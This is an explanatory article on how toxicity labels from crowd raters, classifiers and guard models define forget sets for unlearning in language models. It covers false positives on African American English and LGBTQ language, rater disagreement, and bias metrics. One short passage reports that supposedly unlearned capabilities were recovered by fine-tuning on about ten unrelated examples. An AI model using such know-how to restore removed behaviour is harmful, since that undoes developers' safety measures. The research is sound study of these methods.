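# What unlearning removes when a classifier-labelled dataset defines toxicity

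## What toxicity labels are and how unlearning uses them

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a large collection of text, most of it from the web. Some of that text is abusive, and the model can reproduce it. One remedy is machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data, or a chosen behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Nobody can read millions of comments to choose the data, so developers usually rely on toxicity labels, which are the scores or yes/no marks that stand for toxicity in a dataset.

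Toxicity labels contain errors that researchers have known about for years. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, Google's free toxicity-scoring service. They report that it disproportionately flags African American English (AAE, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak), writing by and about LGBTQ people, and reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in solidarity or affection. When harmless text is labelled toxic, the label is a false positive. A developer who uses the labels to choose what to unlearn is likely to include some false positives along with the abuse.

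### What the datasets count as toxic

Most of the datasets share a definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API. According to the service's page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. This definition depends on how a reader is likely to react, regardless of what the writer meant. It also covers much more than hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion.

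A label's validity is how well it tracks the harm its makers meant it to measure, and the definition of toxicity already creates some problems with validity. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds, so at least some toxic text keeps readers in a discussion. They also argue that Jigsaw's rating instructions let raters mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its expected effect alone, while the public definition requires both.

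### Three sources of labels

Civil Comments is the best-known collection of human ratings. It holds comments that readers left on news sites through a platform of the same name, which closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how crowd workers rated 1.8 million of them as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". "Very Toxic" meant that a comment was very likely to make the rater leave the discussion or stop sharing a view, and "Toxic" meant that it was somewhat likely to. A comment's score is the share of raters who chose either of these two ratings (*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset*, 2023). A score of 0.3 therefore means that three in ten raters found the comment toxic, not that it was mildly toxic, and some of those raters may have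 found it very toxic. The score also doesn't show who those raters were.

Yue and Vance note in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) that each rater saw the comment alone, without the one it answered, and that about two thirds of the comments had only four raters. With four raters, the score can take only five values.

A toxicity classifier is a model that learns from these ratings and then gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. The most widely used is Perspective API, which Jigsaw will shut down on December 31, 2026. The company Unitary trained Detoxify, the main open-source alternative, on Civil Comments and on Wikipedia discussion comments that Jigsaw had also put out for rating. Conversation AI, Jigsaw's research project, describes the toxicity score as a measure of how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic. That is a fair description of any such classifier, and it explains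 most of the errors.

In the Civil Comments data, raters called 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mention homosexuality, because people attack gay men and lesbians online. Borkan and colleagues point out that a model will often learn the simplest association that predicts the labels. Here, that association is between toxicity and identity terms, which are words that name social groups. Jigsaw's early model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a sentence in which the speaker merely agrees with a previous comment scored 32% for toxicity when the speaker was "a Black woman" and 3% when the speaker was "a French man". Swearing has a similar effect. Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the documentation page for one version of Detoxify, warns that the model will probably classify a comment containing profanity as toxic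 whatever the author's tone, even if the author is joking at their own expense.

Data scientists often train toxicity classifiers to predict the share of raters who would call a comment toxic, so if seven raters in ten would, the score should be near 0.7. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores can't be read this way. Jigsaw normalised them against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real collection of text, and the resulting scores don't correspond to severity or to agreement among raters.

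The newest source of labels is the guard model, a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe. Inan and colleagues (2023) write in *Llama Guard*, the paper that introduced Meta's guard model, that building one first requires a list of risk categories and guidelines for separating safe from unsafe text in each. Its successor, Llama Guard 2, labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category that an unsafe text violates. The label therefore depends on a written policy, and policies differ. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies disagree. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a strict mode counts these cases as unsafe and a loose mode counts them as safe, so a text's label can depend on the mode. Text can also be unsafe without being toxic, as when someone politely asks for help poisoning a person.

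General-purpose language models now label toxicity too, with errors of their own. Yue and Vance asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question that the Civil Comments raters had answered. Among comments that the crowd had called non-toxic, the model flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater, checked against the others, flagged 6% and 10% respectively.

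### One harmless comment, step by step

In an invented example, a gay man comments on a news story about noisy neighbours: "My husband and I are two boring old gay men, and you will not find a quieter house on this street."

Suppose that ten crowd workers rate it. Eight choose "Not Toxic", one "Hard to Say" and one "Toxic", which makes a score of 0.1. A developer who wants toxic text for unlearning would probably never see that number, since hardly any text on the web comes with ratings. The developer runs a classifier over a few million unrated comments instead, and this one gets 0.62. (The figure is invented as well, but the cause is the one that Borkan and colleagues describe.)

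A text counts as toxic if its score is above a chosen threshold, but there is no standard threshold. *Reveal and Release* (2025), a study of toxicity unlearning, counts a model's output as toxic above 0.5 and as severely toxic above 0.8. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers use thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting them in their papers. The comment about the quiet house counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. A higher threshold would keep comments like this one out of the toxic data, but the developer would also miss some politely worded hostility, which tends to score low too.

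If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, the comment enters the forget set, which contains the examples that the unlearning method is meant to remove. The retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, used toxic sentences from the ParaDetox dataset as the forget set and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. Wikipedia articles contain few first-person jokes about married life, so a retain set like this does little to directly preserve the model's behaviour on the comment and others like it.

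The method then changes the model's weights, the numbers that training has set, so as to make a combined loss as small as possible:

$$L = L_F + \alpha L_R$$

The forget loss $L_F$ is high as long as the model still responds to the forget set as it did before unlearning. The retain loss $L_R$ grows when the model drifts from its original behaviour on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily that drift is penalised. Methods differ mostly in $L_F$. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training and makes each word of a forget example less likely given the words before it. In the invented comment, for example, "gay men" becomes a less likely continuation of "my husband and I are two boring old".

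Atil and colleagues work on the model's internal activations instead. At several layers of the network they first fit a toxicity direction $v_i$, the direction that best separates activations for text labelled toxic from those for other text. Their forget loss is

$$L_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget set}} \sum_i \left( h_i(x) \cdot v_i \right)^2$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the activation at layer $i$ when the model reaches the last token of the example $x$. The loss reaches zero once the activations have no component left along the toxicity direction. Toxicity fell by 6 to 24% with this loss, against 2 to 3% with one that the authors had borrowed from work on dangerous knowledge. Labels enter twice here, since they determine the forget set and also the direction. If the texts behind $v_i$ include many harmless sentences about gay people with a toxic label, part of what the update removes may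 be a signal for the topic.

Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used a less direct method. They trained GPT-2 models further on comments from the Civil Comments dataset with a toxicity score above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell sixfold, to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts it, stayed about the same. Gradient ascent, which they tried for comparison, also lowered toxicity but ruined the model's predictions on that text. A comment scores above 0.8 only if more than eight in ten raters call it toxic, so the invented comment, at 0.1, would have been left out of the training data.

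In any of these schemes, one mislabelled comment among thousands will hardly change the model. Repeated errors are the concern, because an update acts most strongly on what many examples share. If a classifier raises the score of nearly every sentence containing "gay", it fills the forget set with sentences that have little in common except that word.

### Filters, refusals and unlearning

Developers can also use the same labels at other stages of a model's development. A pretraining filter, for example, uses a word list, a set of rules or a classifier to remove text before training begins. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), reports that such filters make models less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity, and that they marginalise dialects and mentions of minorities. A filter would remove the comment about the quiet house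 before the model was trained on it. In unlearning, the model has usually already learned from thousands of similar comments, and the developer tries to undo part of the result.

Refusal training comes later and has a more modest aim. It teaches the model to decline certain requests, but can leave intact whatever the model would need to comply. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) write that safety training mainly suppresses harmful outputs, while unlearning should remove the capability itself, so that even an attacker with access to the weights cannot recover it. Their method pairs a harmless and a toxic continuation of the same prompt and alters the model until a small classifier can no longer tell the two apart from the model's activations.

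Many methods called unlearning fall short of that standard. According to *GUARD* (2026), a study of unlearning in reasoning models, existing methods make the target text less likely, encourage answers that resemble refusals, or redirect internal representations. Attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned capabilities by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples, which would be hard to explain if the capabilities had been removed.

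### Three meanings of "removed"

A statement that a developer "removed" toxic text can mean several things, with different consequences for, say, a harmless joke about a gay couple that a classifier labelled toxic. The developer may have dropped the joke from a dataset, though the model may still have learned plenty about gay couples from other text. Or the model may produce such jokes less often but still interpret them as accurately as before, and write one if the prompt changes slightly. Or the model's weights may have changed so that it retains less information about gay life, or misclassifies such jokes as insults, and no change of prompt restores the lost ability.

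Unlearning can reduce a behaviour as much outside its target as inside it, while leaving the related knowledge largely intact. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) wanted models to stop reciting certain song lyrics and books word for word but still be able to answer questions about them. In one set of runs, they built the forget sets with a standard keyword search and tested six models. On average, the number of passages a model could recite fell by 21% for the targeted works and by 23% for works they had meant to leave alone. Accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by only about one percentage point.

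The result concerns lyrics and may not carry over to slurs. It does show that counting a model's outputs cannot establish what information it retains, and that unlearning can also impair how it handles text that nobody chose to target. When a faulty toxicity label puts some harmless language by and about marginalized groups in the forget set, it is still unclear whether such language is only missing from the data, whether the model produces it less often, or whether the model loses the ability to use it.

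## Who rates the text and what happens when raters disagree

A comment's toxicity score depends on who happened to read the comment, and on how the makers of the dataset combined conflicting answers.

### How Jigsaw collected the ratings

Jigsaw's earlier ratings cover Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes the collection of one set of labels, for personal attacks. Workers on Crowdflower, a platform for small paid tasks, first had to pass ten test questions. They were tested again during the work, and about 2% were excluded because their accuracy on the test questions fell below 70%. At least ten of the remaining workers judged whether each of about 116,000 comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Their agreement was 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected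 by chance. *Ex Machina* notes that other crowdsourced studies of abusive comments had similar results.

Jigsaw reports that 5,000 crowd workers rated about 160,000 Wikipedia comments for toxicity. The download page for these ratings, Figshare's *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, lists some demographic data on the workers. Jigsaw also released a cruder version for a public competition, with labels of 0 or 1 set by majority vote, according to TensorFlow's documentation. A comment that six raters in ten called toxic therefore gets the same label as one that all ten called toxic.

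Civil Comments instead keeps the share of raters who called a comment toxic, but sources differ on how many raters each comment had. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives 3 to 10 for most comments and thousands for a few, with almost 9,000 raters in total. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), which reuses the data, gives "up to ten", with more for selected comments. Borkan and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, give no figure. Yue and Vance count four raters for most comments, which fits both published ranges.

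Hardly anything is known about who the raters were. On Hugging Face's documentation page for the dataset, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, the entry "Who are the annotators?" is blank. A rough calculation suggests that comments about a minority group would often have been rated by no one from that group. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) puts the LGBTQ share of the US population at 4.5% and the African American share at 13.4%. If the raters had mirrored the population, four random raters would have included no LGBTQ person 83% of the time and no African American 56% of the time.

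With only four raters, a score of 0.5 takes two votes, and a score above 0.8 takes all four, since three votes make only 0.75. Ilharco and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.8 to choose toxic comments, so for most of the dataset every rater had to call a comment toxic. A single rater who recognised a harmless use of a slur could have kept the comment out of the toxic set.

### One reclaimed slur, ten raters

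In another invented example, a lesbian greets her friends online with a slur that lesbians have reclaimed. Ten raters judge the post. Seven of the eight raters who are not lesbians call it toxic, and neither of the two lesbian raters does.

The pooled score is 7/10, or 0.70. A developer could also work out the share within each group and give the two groups equal weight:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{7}{8} + \frac{0}{2}\right) \approx 0.44$$

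| Way of combining the votes | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten raters pooled | 0.70 | toxic | not toxic |
| Majority vote, as in the Wikipedia competition data | 1 | toxic | toxic |
| Outsiders and group members weighted equally | 0.44 | not toxic | not toxic |
| Outsiders only | 0.88 | toxic | toxic |
| Group members only | 0 | not toxic | not toxic |

At a threshold of 0.5, the choice between pooling and equal weighting decides whether the post enters the forget set. At 0.8, the post is left out either way because both scores are too low. The majority vote loses the most information because it turns 0.70 into 1, and no later threshold can recover the dissenting votes.

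However, equal weighting means that one careless rating can decide the outcome when a group has only two people. Each lesbian rater's vote now counts four times as much as an outsider's. If one of the two had called the post toxic, the score would have risen from 0.44 to 0.69 and the post would have been back in the forget set.

### How much raters differ

The example assumes that group members find less toxicity than outsiders do. For comments in general, the evidence points slightly the other way.

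For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 US residents to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the anonymous forum 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic", and all five chose the same point for only 15% of the comments. That figure overstates disagreement about ordinary text, because the researchers oversampled comments that had divided raters in a pilot, and because two people can choose different points on the scale while agreeing that a comment is toxic.

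With other traits held constant, LGBTQ participants had 1.64 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic. If other participants flagged 20% of comments, for example, LGBTQ participants would flag about 29%. Having been targeted by online abuse multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having seen others targeted multiplied them by 0.78, perhaps because people get used to it. Religion had a larger effect than any of these, with people who called it very important having 1.84 times the odds of those who called it unimportant. But these were random comments, many of them hostile, so the result is weak evidence of how LGBTQ raters would judge a joke between friends.

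Goyal and colleagues compared three pools of US raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. They selected 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, of which a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third were a general sample. Each pool gave every comment five ratings. On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool.

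The averages hide disagreements in both directions. On about 12% of comments, the mean rating of the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools had the same mean. Four of five control raters, but no LGBTQ raters, called this sentence toxic: "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Another comment described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, and all of the LGBTQ raters but none of the control raters called it toxic. Labels from the control pool alone would put the first comment in a forget set and leave the second out. Weighting the two pools equally gives the comments scores of 0.4 and 0.5, so a rule that counts 0.5 or higher as toxic would label both as the LGBTQ raters did.

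Those examples come from the hundred comments with the largest gaps, and some gaps that large would appear by chance between any two pools of five people. To separate chance from real differences, researchers need many more ratings of the same text. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides them for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. In the smaller of its two sets, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers aimed to recruit roughly equal numbers from twelve groups, defined by three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. The larger set has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the United States and India. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models can simulate people's answers, reuses the larger set and reports an average of 72 responses per question. With this many answers, a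 researcher can repeatedly draw three or five raters at random and see how much the resulting label depends on who was drawn. However, the raters judged safety, which includes misinformation and dangerous advice as well as abuse.

### Beliefs as well as identities

Two raters from the same group can hold very different beliefs, and *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured both group membership and beliefs. In its first study, 641 people rated 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English (AAE) and five with swearing. The raters also answered questionnaires on topics including their politics, attachment to tradition and racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists.

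Raters who scored higher on racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, which is strong for research of this kind. They also rated the AAE posts as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, accounting for less than 1% of the variation. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, report the two findings side by side, as Sap and colleagues do in their abstract. Both papers give the directions correctly, but a reader would not guess how much weaker the AAE result is.

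Black and white raters did not differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts, although the researchers had expected them to. Knowing the dialect may matter more than belonging to the group. In an earlier experiment by Sap and other colleagues, raters became less likely to call a tweet offensive once they were told its probable dialect. The five AAE posts in the later study also contained no swearing or slurs, so the study could not test how people judge reclaimed slurs.

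In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters for each post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English (AAE) as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The political gap in racism ratings was widest for AAE posts that contained a reclaimed form of the n-word, with a coefficient of 0.47 compared with 0.21 for AAE posts overall. A dataset's labels for such posts could therefore change with the raters' politics, even if their racial mix stayed the same.

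Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective API's scores for anti-Black posts with people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. The researchers call this a pilot, and the difference between the correlations falls just short of statistical significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.056).

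### Keeping the disagreement in the model

The simplest remedy is to stop converting votes to a yes or no. Wulczyn and colleagues trained the same classifiers twice, once on the majority label and once on the share of raters who saw an attack. Training on shares worked better even for predicting the majority. In their best design, the chance that the classifier ranked an attack above a harmless comment rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. This is probably because comments that 60% of raters consider attacks differ from those that all raters do, and the majority label discards that difference. The share still doesn't record who cast the votes, so the reclaimed slur would still be labelled 0.70.

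A developer can also change who does the rating. Goyal and colleagues trained one classifier on each pool's ratings and tested all three on HateCheck, a set of short test cases for hate speech detection. The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings ranked the toxic text above the harmless one in 79% of pairs, compared with 75% for the control classifier and 66% for Perspective API, which had far more training data. On Civil Comments, the LGBTQ-trained classifier came last, at 87%. The anonymous crowd labelled that test, so a classifier that learned a different view of toxicity may score lower for disagreeing with them.

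Davani and colleagues (2022) keep every rater in the model. The procedure has three steps:

1. A shared network turns each comment into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Each rater has a separate small output layer, which learns to predict that rater's answer from those numbers. It trains only on comments that the rater actually judged.
3. For a new comment, all the output layers make predictions. The developer can average them, take a majority, or use their spread as a sign of how contested the comment is.

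Aroyo and colleagues report that this design improved performance on subjective tasks such as hate speech detection. It requires a record of which rater gave which answer, which the averaged scores don't include, but Jigsaw has released the individual ratings for Civil Comments. Fewer than 9,000 raters judged about 1.8 million comments, with at least three raters for each comment, so the average rater must have judged at least 600.

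Jury learning (Gordon et al., 2022) also lets the developer choose whose predicted answers count. The developer sets the make-up of a jury, for example twelve seats with six for members of the group that a slur targets. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts how each would judge the text, and combines the predictions. It repeats the draw many times so that the outcome does not depend on a few individuals.

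Suppose that the predicted votes for the reclaimed slur follow the pattern in the example, with seven eighths of outsiders and no group members calling it toxic. A jury of six outsiders and six lesbians gives the post a score of 0.44. Replacing one of the lesbians with an outsider raises the score to 0.51, which makes the post toxic at a threshold of 0.5. A single seat can therefore decide the label. An ordinary average also depends on the mix of raters, but that mix is determined by who signed up for the work, and nobody has to justify it.

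A jury also requires information about raters that many datasets lack. A developer who wants six lesbian jurors can't select them from the individual ratings for Civil Comments if nothing identifies which raters are lesbian. Goyal and colleagues published ratings labelled with each rater's pool. Kumar and colleagues asked each participant for demographic details and also released their ratings.

### Error, and disagreement within groups

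One objection to this is that some disagreement is error. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their smaller set for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A model that predicts each rater's labels would learn those habits along with the other raters' considered opinions.

Extra raters reduce the effect of random mistakes. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, ten people rated each comment. The running score had settled close to the ten-person average for 37% of comments after two ratings and for 78% after five. But adding raters from the same pool can't correct for the pool's make-up. If it contains hardly any lesbians, the score for the reclaimed slur will settle on the outsiders' view, and the additional ratings will make that score look more reliable.

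Test questions catch careless workers, but who else they exclude depends on who writes the answers. A test that included reclaimed slurs, with answers written by an outsider, could have disqualified the two lesbian raters in the example and kept the seven who were mistaken. Goyal and colleagues required candidates to get at least 75% on a set of screening questions. To avoid imposing an answer, they left out ambiguous questions about the groups in the study.

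Missing context also causes disagreement, since a rater who sees a comment alone has to guess what it was replying to. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of samples toxic when they could see the context. According to Jigsaw's summary of another experiment, context made some comments seem more toxic and others less.

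Jigsaw's rating question makes errors harder to identify, because a rater who answers honestly about leaving a discussion can't really be wrong, even if the answer reflects racist beliefs. Excluding such answers may be justified, but only on moral or practical grounds.

The other objection is that group members also disagree with each other. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of AAE, all with training in linguistics, to judge web texts that contained features of the dialect. Their agreement, measured by kappa, where 0 again means chance, was 0.62 on whether a native speaker had written the text, 0.19 on whether a language model could appropriately generate it, and −0.02 on whether it portrayed a harmful stereotype. A jury seat reserved for "an AAE speaker" could therefore produce quite different labels depending on which speaker filled it.

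Kumar and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They adjusted Perspective API's threshold to fit people's own ratings. Accuracy improved by 86% on average when each person had a separate threshold, but by only 22% when each demographic group shared one. Most of the variation in ratings that the single standard threshold didn't capture was therefore between individuals.

Raters from one targeted group also can't stand in for raters from another. Goyal and colleagues' classifier trained on labels from African American raters was better than the control classifier at telling harmless comments with the word "Muslim" from toxic comments without it, but worse at the same task for "gay" and "queer".

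Knowing the raters' groups still gives a developer a reason to recheck a comment that members and outsiders rated differently, even though it doesn't determine the right label. In the example, all seven toxic votes came from outsiders. Anyone with the individual votes and the raters' groups could see this and ask more lesbians before adding the post to a forget set. With only the 0.70 score, a developer can't distinguish the post from an ordinary insult that three inattentive raters missed.

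## Testing a classifier for dialect and identity errors

A toxicity classifier condenses raters' votes into a single score, and a developer who downloads the classifier usually can't see the votes or which groups the raters belong to. The developer can still test the classifier on text whose correct label is clear before using its scores to choose examples for a forget set.

Overall accuracy is a poor test for dialect and identity errors. According to Borkan and colleagues, raters checked 450,000 of the Civil Comments for mentions of identity, and about 11,000 (2.4%) mentioned homosexuality. A classifier could mislabel every harmless comment among those 11,000 and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy.

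### Why identity terms become false signals

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, explained the problem with word counts. They trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same share holds for the training data, the proportion of comments containing "gay" that are toxic is roughly

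$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

For "black", the same calculation gives 11%, close to the average. A classifier that used only whether a comment contained "gay" would do best by labelling all such comments toxic. One that also used the surrounding text could do better by learning to distinguish hostile uses from harmless ones, but that takes many harmless examples, and by this estimate the data had fewer than 300.

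Word counts don't predict every classifier error. "Bisexual" was rarer in the toxic Wikipedia comments than in the comments overall, yet Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective API gave harmless sentences containing "bisexual" higher toxicity scores than most other harmless sentences. Perspective's training data may have differed from the Wikipedia comments, but a developer still has to test each term.

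The simplest test uses templates. Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity terms into sentences such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", which produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Only the term changes within a template, so any difference in score must come from the term. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives a similar pair of sentences for toxic-bert, an older classifier from Unitary. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and the same sentence with "Muslim" scored 0.90. At a threshold of 0.7, a developer would put only the sentence about the Muslim man in the forget set.

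### Three measures for one group

Templates are artificial, so developers also need to measure errors on real comments. Borkan and colleagues proposed three measures for this, all based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Each measure restricts the comparison in a different way:

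- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that all mention the group. A low value means that the classifier can't separate abuse of the group from ordinary talk about it.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless comments that do. A low value means that harmless comments about the group often outscore real abuse, which leads to false positives.
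- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value means that the classifier is likely to miss abuse of the group.

Suppose that a classifier gives twelve invented comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of gay people | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 |
| Mention of gay people | 0.40, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.95 |

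The subgroup AUC is 1, because all three toxic comments about gay people outscore all three harmless ones. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC compares the toxic comments in the top row with the harmless ones in the bottom row. The toxic comment at 0.60 outscores one harmless comment, the one at 0.70 outscores two, and the one at 0.90 outscores all three. The toxic comment therefore scores higher in six of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.67. The AUC for all twelve comments is 0.92, which would look good in a table of results.

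At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier flags two of the three harmless comments about gay people and no other harmless comment. A threshold of 0.78 would flag none of the harmless comments, but it would also miss two of the three toxic comments that don't mention gay people, so no single threshold works for both rows.

An early version of Perspective API had almost exactly this fault. On template sentences, Borkan and colleagues measured a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "gay" but a BPSN AUC of 0.57. For "homosexual" the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word outscored a toxic sentence without it more often than not. A developer could have dealt with this by setting a higher threshold for sentences with those words. But among short real comments about gay men and lesbians, the scores of toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely, so no threshold could separate them.

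These measures have two weaknesses for someone building a forget set. They don't take the threshold into account, so a developer who has settled on 0.5 also needs the false positive rate at that threshold, which is the share of harmless comments about the group that score above it. They also depend on the test labels being right. If four raters wrongly called a comment toxic and the classifier gives it a high score, that score counts as a success on all three measures.

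### Errors on African American English

A dialect is harder to test than an identity term because there is no single word to search for. Most studies rely on a statistical model that Blodgett and other researchers built from US census data and tweets with known locations. The model uses a tweet's words to estimate how likely the tweet is to be in African American English (AAE) or in "white-aligned" English, the kind associated with white neighbourhoods.

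Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, applied this model to two widely used collections of labelled tweets. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly labelled 46% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. The second wrongly labelled 26% of the non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of the white-aligned ones.

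The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on AAE tweets (94%) than on white-aligned ones (88%), probably because raters had labelled most of the AAE tweets in that collection offensive, so a classifier that did the same usually matched their labels. A developer who compared only accuracy across dialects would have concluded that the classifier worked better for AAE.

Those error rates also depend on the raters' labels being correct, which the same paper gives reason to doubt through the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which raters learned a tweet's probable dialect. Separate groups of workers judged 1,351 tweets, with five ratings for each tweet in each condition. When raters had no information about dialect, they said that an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of answers. The figure fell to 33.1% when the task named the dialect and to 30.1% when it asked raters to consider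 the author's likely race. Raters gave significantly lower answers about whether the tweets offended them personally only when the task mentioned race. About three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment therefore shows that the labels depend on what raters know about the author, but it can't establish which set of labels is correct.

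The bias appears in more than two datasets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections of tweets and ran them on tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE or mostly in white-aligned English. The five classifiers had eleven negative labels between them, such as "hate", "sexism" and "spam", and applied nine of them significantly more often to AAE tweets. The largest gap was for "offensive", which was applied to 17% of AAE tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. Even a classifier trained on expert labels, from feminist and anti-racist activists, labelled AAE tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

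Neither study can rule out that AAE tweets contain more abuse than white-aligned ones, because nobody had labelled the comparison tweets for abuse. Davidson and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing only tweets that shared a particular word. For tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word, the gaps between dialects mostly shrank, and a few reversed. One classifier hardly discriminated by dialect in this comparison, labelling 91% of the AAE tweets and 93% of the white-aligned ones hateful. But the word was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets, so a classifier that flags nearly every use of it will still remove far more AAE.

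### Swear words or grammar

A developer can find the affected text with a search if a few words cause most of the errors, but errors caused by the grammar of African American English will be spread through ordinary sentences.

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, trained two classifiers on the same tweet collections that Sap and colleagues used. They then replaced the swear words or slurs in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "butt" for "ass". One classifier labelled 96% of the original tweets offensive, and 64% of the reworded ones. With the other classifier, the share labelled "hateful" fell from 28% to 5%, and the share labelled "abusive" fell from 68% to 51%.

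To test grammar, Harris and colleagues searched 50,000 AAE tweets for four types of feature, such as double negatives and the habitual "be" in "he be working out". Tweets with one of these features were classified as offensive 25 to 29% of the time, compared with 28% for AAE tweets in general. They conclude that these features appear to have little effect, but this is weaker evidence than the rewording test because it compares AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, and those without a listed feature may well contain other AAE grammar. A better test, which they recommend for future work, would put the same sentence into both dialects.

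Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word experiment and also found that rewording reduced the flags, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the choice of replacement words. The original team had checked 50 reworded tweets by hand and found that 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Some of the remaining flags may therefore come from swear words that the procedure missed.

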